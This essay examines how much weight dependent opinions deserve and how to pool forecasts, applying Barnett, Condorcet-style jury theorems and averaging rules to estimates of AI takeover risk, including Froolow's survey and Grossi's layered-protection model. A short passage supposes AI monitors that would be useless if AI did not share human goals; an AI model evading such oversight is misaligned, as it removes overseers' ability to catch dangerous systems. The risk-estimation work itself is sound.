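Philosophers have examined how much weight an extra opinion deserves when it isn't independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student cheating on a logic exam who sees that Beth and Chad gave one answer and Anna the other. All three are equally good at logic, so the majority answer seems the better choice, unless Chad copied from Beth.

In a 2013 argument that Barnett sets out, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged the common view that copied beliefs never add evidence. Chad might have checked Beth's working before accepting it, or at least made sure that she was good at logic. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence, and in such cases his agreement gives the student some evidence. If he would have copied anybody, his answer adds no evidence, but Lackey thinks that is because he is irrational.

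Barnett agrees about most of these cases but explains them differently. On his account, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty, so Chad's agreement matters only if he might have disagreed. In Barnett's examples, Beth is right five times out of six, and a careful Chad has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake she makes. If the question has two possible answers and Beth and Chad agree, the probability that they are right depends on how Chad works.

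| How Chad gets his answer | Probability that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| Copies Beth blindly | 83% |
| Copies Beth but catches half her mistakes | 91% |
| Works alone and is as good as Beth | 96% |

Most forum readers are probably near the middle row. They didn't invent the argument for a compact core of intelligence, but some of them checked it, and Greenblatt and others found serious problems with Byrnes's version. If readers who find a mistake lose interest and those who find none join the field, the agreement of those who stay is predictable, so it is little evidence that the argument is right. The better evidence is how many people checked the argument and left, which surveys of those who stayed can't measure.

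### Why a shared argument has the same effect

Even when people reason for themselves instead of copying others, their opinions may not each count in full. Barnett gives an example. Dawn can tell a chick's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way the chick struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. Dawn judges a particular chick to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An observer should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all used the same method, and it is no more reliable than Dawn's.

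Even if millions of people discovered the same method separately, their agreement would count as one opinion, because anyone who knew the method could have predicted it. So if a hundred people reason correctly from the compact view to the three claims, they provide roughly one judgement about whether the compact view is true.

People can apply real arguments badly, unlike Barnett's chick-sexing methods. So when many people separately work through an argument and reach the same conclusion, there is more reason to think the conclusion follows from the premises. Their agreement adds much less support for the premises themselves. For example, many people could correctly work out what would follow if there were a simple undiscovered learning algorithm, without learning whether one exists.

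Both explanations therefore make the number of believers weaker evidence that the belief is true. We should examine the argument if the believers share one, or assess their teacher's judgement if they share a teacher. The same problem applies to sceptics who rely on base rates, since eighty superforecasters who chose the same historical comparison would provide little more evidence than one who chose it well.

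### Shared evidence in jury theorems

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the classic reason for trusting large groups. If each juror is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, examine what independence should mean here. The truth influences every juror, which is enough to make their opinions correlated. So the usual condition is that, once we know whether the defendant is guilty, learning one juror's opinion gives us no further information about another's.

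That condition fails whenever something besides the truth affects several jurors. If sunny weather makes them all more lenient, a second "innocent" vote is more likely given a first, even when the defendant is guilty. Shared evidence has the same effect, since a lying witness misleads every juror. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore consider the whole problem the jury faces, including all the common influences on its members. Each juror is probably right on easy problems and probably wrong on hard ones, where the evidence is misleading. In their simplest model, as the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the problem is easy, which is less than 1.

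For example, if 70% of problems are easy, and each juror is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% of the time on hard ones, then a single juror is right 54% of the time overall.

| Jurors | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if jurors share the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 11 | 61% | 60% |
| 101 | 79% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 70% |

The extra 900 jurors in the last row add 20 points in one column and one point in the other. People who believe in a compact core of intelligence rely heavily on a few facts about the brain, such as the small genome, the uniform cortex and the short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees. If those facts are a good guide to AI, a large majority of the people who study them will probably reach the right answer. If they are misleading, perhaps because evolution needed an enormous search to find the brain's short recipe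 and rediscovering it is just as hard, each new person who studies them will probably make a wrong majority more likely.

This also shows how little we can learn about truth from the screening-off test. Beliefs pass the test if they become unrelated once we take account of their common cause, and Dietrich and Spiekermann show that this happens whenever people's opinions don't influence one another directly. But their argument about majorities requires more, because it must also take account of the true answer. Beliefs could pass the test even if their common cause were a mistake. On a forum, where people influence one another directly, beliefs will often fail even the screening-off test.

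### Social origin and truth

A belief isn't false just because people learned it from their friends. Most people learned at school that germs cause disease, and very few have checked. Kelly, who wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", also said that students who adopt their teacher's opinion aren't less reliable for doing so. If the teacher is better at judging arguments, they may be more reliable than they would be on their own. He argued that their opinions add nothing to the teacher's.

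Kelly also points out that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in past decades, and no weaker if they had been much lower. Similarly, the case for a compact core of intelligence became neither stronger nor weaker when philanthropists began paying for student groups that discuss it. Showing that most believers learned of the idea from one website gives us no reason to think that the cortex is a collection of unrelated tools.

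Evidence about where experts' beliefs come from matters most to people who can't judge the arguments themselves, such as an official who has read only a summary of a survey. If that official learns that a hundred worried experts learned from the same few teachers, they have good reason to give less weight to how many of them there are. A neuroscientist who can assess Byrnes's claim about the six layers of the cortex has much less need for that number.

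## Combining forecasts when the disagreement has one source

An official who can't judge the arguments about AI takeover may still need a single probability. In 2022 Froolow, a writer with a background in health economics, produced one from the answers of 42 people. Much of the dispute that followed was about how to average conflicting estimates, and the right method depends on why people disagree.

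### How 42 people became 5,000

Froolow (2022) wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a prize competition run by the FTX Future Fund. The fund put the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, once general AI exists, at 15%, and said that an estimate as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. Froolow's estimate was 1.6%.

The 42 respondents, mostly readers of AI risk forums, answered a version of Carlsmith's questions conditional on general AI arriving. Froolow averaged their answers with the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.

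| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use general AI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI gets inputs that let it do a great deal of damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity has lost control | 57.0% |
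| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% |

When the survey asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%. Both figures are above the fund's 15%, so the low result came from the next stage.

Froolow borrowed that stage from a 2018 paper on the apparent absence of alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer picked a respondent at random separately for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers to get the forecast of an imaginary respondent. It repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the imaginary respondents had a forecast below 3%, and about 5% had one of 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%.

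The forecasts came out low because they multiply the probabilities of six steps, and a high answer at one step can't make up for a low answer at another. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Someone who gives a tiny probability to three steps also affects about three times as many imaginary respondents as someone who does so for only one.

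The simulation draws each step independently, so it loses any consistency in a person's answers. There are about 5.5 billion ways to fill six steps from 42 people, and only 42 of them use one person's answers throughout. One reader showed the effect with two imaginary forecasters, Aida, who gives 10% to every step, and Bjorn, who gives 99%. Aida's probability for all six steps is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. If a computer instead picks each answer at random from the two, only one simulated respondent in 32 matches either forecaster on every step, and the average falls to 2.6%.

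Froolow acknowledged that the method is unreliable when the steps are correlated, and found somewhat more correlation in the survey than chance would produce. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow also multiplied together each respondent's own six answers.

| | Steps drawn from random people | Each person's six answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Plain average | 9.7% | 17.3% |

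The 9.7% that several critics wanted as the headline figure also comes from the scrambled answers, and it is almost exactly the product of the plain averages for the six steps. With each person's answers kept together, the plain average is 17.3%, slightly above the estimate Froolow was trying to overturn. Some people skipped questions, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Carlsmith's reviewers showed the same effect.

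Froolow thought that an error of about half was tolerable when estimates differed by factors of ten or more. The 1.6% figure also depends heavily on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step.

### The exchange over averages

A critic who worked at the FTX Foundation described a bet where using the geometric mean leads to a bad decision. A player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player doesn't know which. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the two cases are equally likely, so it is 25% overall. An offer of $80 for a win against a loss of $20 is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds for 1% and 49% gives about 9%, at which the same offer appears to lose $11 on average. Someone who played many times with new coins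 each time would win about a quarter of the games, so 25% is the right figure.

Froolow had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and answered that any single number leaves out what matters. Froolow thought a funder should ask whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, because the two call for different plans.

This is good advice about planning, but a funder who has to choose a budget before knowing the answer still needs a probability, and the critic's bet shows how to get one. The simulation also represents the possible worlds poorly, because most of its 5,000 forecasts use combinations of opinions that no respondent held.

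### The plain average and the geometric mean of odds

If two equally large camps put the probability of an AI takeover at 50% and 0.1%, the plain average is about 25%. The odds are 1 and about 0.001, and their geometric mean is about 0.032, which is a probability of about 3%.

| Forecast of the more sceptical camp (the other says 50%) | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
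| 0.1% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.0001% | 25% | 0.1% |

The plain average and the geometric mean are close when the forecasters nearly agree. When one camp's forecast is extremely low, lowering it further hardly changes the plain average but keeps reducing the geometric mean.

The geometric mean has a better record than the plain average on questions with known answers. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 people, and the geometric mean beat both the plain average and the median. On 899 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, against 0.122 for the plain average. The gap is small, and few of these questions resembled AI takeover. The questions had clear answers, and the forecasters often knew different things.

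The geometric mean also makes sense when extreme forecasts reflect special knowledge. If a passer-by gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing this year, and an engineer who has inspected it says one in a million, the engineer's figure should greatly lower the combined forecast.

A more technical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people pool their forecasts before or after they learn new evidence. Suppose something happens that would occur 80% of the time if a takeover were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. Everyone's odds should then rise fourfold, and so does the geometric mean of those odds. The plain average of the forecasts doesn't have this property. It was 25% before the news, and updating it gives 57%, but the camps' updated forecasts are 80% and 0.4%, which average 40%.

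The plain average passes this test if the weights are updated too. The camp that said 50% expected this evidence half the time, while the camp that said 0.1% expected it only about 20% of the time, so the first camp's weight should rise from 50% to 71%. With the new weights, the average of 80% and 0.4% is 57%, which matches the result of updating the original average directly.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the main reason for preferring the plain average. If one forecaster or model is roughly right and the others add nothing, but we don't know which one is right, then the probability is the average of their answers. The essay also points out that the geometric mean of the odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The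 geometric mean gives each event 32.5%, which leaves 2.5% unassigned. Rescaling the numbers to total 100% would make an event's probability depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

In one counter-example from readers of the essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million and a tenth says one in ten. The plain average is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket well worth buying. One careless forecaster can determine a plain average by guessing far too high, or a geometric mean by guessing far too low.

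A card game described by Toby Ord shows that no formula using only the forecasts can always be right. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately gives the third player a 50% chance. Neither can be holding the king, or they would have said 0%. So the third player has it and is certain to win, though every kind of average gives 50%.

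*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves a more general limit by comparing rules for combining forecasts with an ideal forecaster who knows what information each expert has. As the number of experts grows, no rule that lacks this knowledge can guarantee a better result than always forecasting 50%, even if the experts' information is independent. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary averages do much better on ordinary questions. But a better guarantee requires knowing something about where the forecasts came from.

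After eight weeks of argument in the 2023 project, the two camps' medians were still 0.12% and 20%. If the sceptics had known something decisive, as the bridge engineer did, they had plenty of time to share it, so most of the remaining disagreement seems to have been a difference in judgement. I therefore think the plain average, about 10%, summarises the medians better than the geometric mean of their odds, about 1.7%. Someone who trusts the sceptics' forecasting records more can give their median more than half the weight, which is easier to defend than using a formula that does so implicitly.

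### Extremising

Both rules give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Extremising pushes a pooled forecast further towards 0% or 100%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For example, squaring odds of 3 to 1 (75%) gives 9 to 1 (90%).

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case in which this is correct. Two experts begin at 50%, each collects separate evidence against a proposition, and both end at 25%. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds to a third of their starting value, so someone who has both pieces of evidence should cut them to a ninth, which gives 10%. The starting point also matters, because if both experts had begun at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would justify 50%.

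If both experts instead read the same paper and found it equally convincing, there is only one piece of evidence, so the combined forecast stays at 25%. A reader of the essay described a less extreme version, in which experts watch one process unfold and each stops watching at a different moment. Whoever watched longest knows everything the others know. In the reader's simulations, averaging the logarithms of the odds worked better than averaging probabilities, but extremising made no sense because the experts had no separate evidence to combine.

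The difference grows quickly with more people. Suppose 20 people start at 10%, hear the argument for a compact core of intelligence, and rise to 25%. If we wrongly treat them as having 20 separate pieces of evidence, we triple the odds twenty times and get almost 400 million to 1 in favour. If they all heard the same argument, the combined forecast should be 25%. Someone who checked the argument carefully adds a little evidence, as in Barnett's exam example, but far too little to triple the odds.

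Extremising has improved forecasts on geopolitical and Metaculus questions, where one forecaster may have read a budget and another may know a minister. It would suit the takeover question if, say, a neuroscientist, a chip designer and a military planner had each reached the same conclusion from their own field, but it doesn't suit the forecasts of a hundred people who learned the argument from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing.

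### Counting the effective number of forecasters

Statisticians have a formula for how much dependent opinions are worth. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If each forecast has an error variance of s², the average of m independent forecasts has an error variance of s² ÷ m. The average of n forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r has an error variance of s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number of forecasters. With 20 forecasters and r = 0.5, the effective number is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

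| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many forecasters join, the effective number of independent forecasters never exceeds 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found a similar limit for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit when it combines experts' log odds.

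The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and every pair equally correlated, and neither is true of people split into camps. Its r is also the correlation between people's errors, whereas a survey could measure the correlation between their beliefs. Nobody can observe the errors in forecasts of AI takeover until there is a takeover or a very long period without one. We could estimate r from questions that have already resolved, but people who make independent mistakes about elections may make the same mistake about intelligence.

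Learning from past cases how best to combine experts' forecasts is also hard. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts, mainly because their information can be correlated in any way. If their information is independent given the outcome, far fewer cases are needed, and the number doesn't depend on how many experts there are. There are no past cases of AI takeover to learn from.

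The formula is still useful when forecasters fall into camps. Suppose 20 forecasters belong to two camps of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 within a camp and 0.1 between camps. Extending the formula to use both correlations gives an effective number of about 2, one for each camp. If 80 more people join in equal numbers, the effective number barely changes. If all 80 join one camp, it falls to about 1.3, and the plain average becomes less reliable than it was with 20 forecasters.

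The pooled forecast also depends on how many people are in each camp. If 90 people say 50% and 10 say 0.1%, the plain average is 45%, but it drops to 5% if the camp sizes are reversed. The geometric mean of the odds drops from 33% to 0.2%. Either side could therefore change the pooled forecast under both rules by recruiting more people, even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

### Why averaging creates a link between claims

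In the half-and-half example, one camp gives each of the three claims 80%, the other gives each 10%, and everyone treats the claims as independent. Averaging the two camps' probabilities for the full scenario gives 26%, while multiplying the average probabilities of the individual claims gives 9%, so the claims are correlated in the averaged forecast.

In 1977 the philosopher Robert Laddaga criticized plain averaging for failing to preserve independence between claims. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner later proved that a different formula won't generally remove the problem. If there are at least five possible outcomes, and the three claims about takeover produce eight, then within a large class of reasonable pooling rules, the only ones that always preserve independence are those that copy a single forecaster.

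Genest and Wagner took their result as an argument against trying to preserve independence, and the takeover case supports them. A fast takeoff would suggest to an observer who doesn't know which camp is right that the first camp understands AI better. She should then raise her probability of a dominant actor, even though nobody in either camp would.

The geometric mean behaves differently here, but no better. If we pool the same two camps' probabilities for all eight outcomes and rescale, each claim gets 40%, the claims remain independent, and the full scenario gets 6.4%. If we instead pool and rescale only their probabilities that the full scenario will or won't happen, it gets 3.1%. The plain average gives 26% both ways. Anyone using the geometric mean therefore has to decide how to divide up the possible outcomes before pooling, and that choice can double the answer.

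To use the plain average, a group only has to ask each person for the probability of the whole scenario, or of each of the eight outcomes, and then average the answers.

### Pooling over views

If most of the disagreement comes from one question about intelligence, forecasters can answer that question separately. They estimate how likely the compact view is to be right, and then how likely a takeover scenario is if it is right and if it is wrong:

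P(scenario) = P(compact) × P(scenario if compact) + P(not compact) × P(scenario if not compact)

Suppose there are two forecasters, Mira and Tom. Mira gives a 50% probability to a scenario that combines a fast takeoff, a dominant actor and a decisive strike, and Tom gives it 0.1%.

| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the compact view is right | 90% | 0.2% |
| Full scenario if it is right | 55% | 40% |
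| Full scenario if it is wrong | 5% | 0.02% |
| Full scenario overall | 50% | 0.1% |

Their overall forecasts differ by a factor of 500, but they nearly agree about what would happen if intelligence were compact. Pooling only the overall forecasts hides that agreement. It also hides Tom's view of a compact world, which barely affects his overall forecast because he thinks such a world is so unlikely.

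Averaging their answers gives the full scenario a probability of 47.5% if the compact view is right and about 2.5% if it is wrong. We still have to decide how much weight the compact view deserves.

| Probability of the compact view | Full scenario |
|---|---|
| 45% (plain average of Mira and Tom) | 23% |
| 12% (geometric mean of their odds) | 8% |
| 1% | 3% |

The choice between averages still matters, but less, since the two rules now give 23% and 8% instead of 25% and 3%. It is also clearer which rule to use. If Mira has studied the cortex and Tom has trained language models, they may have different evidence about intelligence, which favours the geometric mean. If they have read the same essays and disagree about how convincing the essays are, the plain average is better.

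A forecaster can also use this method to update on news. Suppose she gives the compact view 10%, and so the full scenario 7%. Then a new learning system of the kind Byrnes expects appears, and she thinks this is ten times as likely if the compact view is right as if it is wrong. Her probability rises to about 53% for the compact view and about 26% for the full scenario. She could not work this out from a pooled forecast of 7% alone.

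### One person who is unsure

This also applies to a single forecaster. Suppose she thinks the compact view is 30% likely. She gives each of the three claims 80% if the view is right and 10% if it is wrong, and treats them as independent in either case. Her overall probability for each claim is 31%. Multiplying the three figures gives 3% for the full scenario, but the right answer is 30% of 51% plus 70% of 0.1%, or about 15%.

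She made the same mistake as a group that multiplies its averages, because she is unsure which of the two camps is right. She can avoid it by going through the scenario twice, once supposing that intelligence is compact and once supposing that it isn't, and combining the results only at the end. Anyone who fills in a list of steps like Carlsmith's can do the same. Carlsmith's instruction to assume the earlier steps have happened gives the right answer if people follow it fully, but to do that they have to revise their opinion of intelligence at every step, which few people do by instinct.

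Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, found a similar mistake in a model with four layers of protection against AI, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, all four fail 6.25% of the time. One layer is making AI share human goals, and another is watching AI systems and switching off dangerous ones. Other AI would probably do much of the watching, and it would be useless if AI didn't share human goals. Allowing for this link raises the risk to about 9.4%, and adding another link raises it to 10.4%. Grossi's figures rely on treating unknown options as equally likely, a principle he admits is controversial, but the links would raise the risk under many other assumptions too.

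### Missing views, mixed positions and disputed weights

Two views may be too few. Intelligence is either compact or it isn't, but "not compact" includes Hanson's emulation economy, Critch's automated companies, and a takeoff driven by enormous numbers of AI researchers, as in *AI 2027*. These futures carry very different risks, so a single estimate for all of them may be little more than a guess. Forecasters can divide the category, for example by treating rapid progress with existing methods as a separate view.

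There will still be possibilities nobody has thought of, and Grossi shows how much trouble a catch-all category for them can cause. If we add "some other way for humanity to survive" to the four layers and give it a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to about 3.1%. If we then learn that the category contains four separate ways to survive, each as likely to fail, the risk drops to 0.4%. The model doesn't specify how many there are. For takeover views, the catch-all could move the answer either way. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the compact view, 70% to its rivals and 20% to views nobody has described, and thinks the full scenario could have any probability from 0% to 50% under those undescribed views. With Mira and Tom's averages for the other two categories, her answer could be anywhere from 6.5% to 16.5%. She couldn't justify a narrower range without knowing more about the undescribed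 views.

If a forecaster assumes that everyone who accepts the compact view accepts all three claims, and that everyone who rejects it rejects all three, the forecast also leaves out mixed positions like Drexler's and Kokotajlo's. The formula doesn't require this assumption. Within each view, forecasters can give a probability to each of the eight combinations of claims. In the half-and-half example, 48% of the people who held the compact view accepted only one or two of the claims. Forecasters can also keep any direct link between claims, such as Christiano's opinion that a faster takeoff makes a dominant actor more likely.

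Drexler's view is also hard to represent, because he accepted a short recipe for learning but doubted that it would produce one all-powerful agent. To include it, forecasters would have to ask about compactness, power and quick improvement separately, which gives eight possible views and 64 combinations of views and outcomes. Few people could supply 64 sensible probabilities, so in practice forecasters have to choose between a crude model and a finer one that they can't fill in.

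The most serious objection is that people dispute the weights as much as the forecasts. Mira gives the compact view 450 times the probability that Tom does, and we can't determine which of them is right by pooling over views.

But people can investigate a dispute about weights, whereas they can't safely run an experiment to find out whether an AI will take over the world. Neuroscientists can study whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm, and engineers can watch whether new methods improve suddenly or gradually. The weights on the two views would then change with the results.
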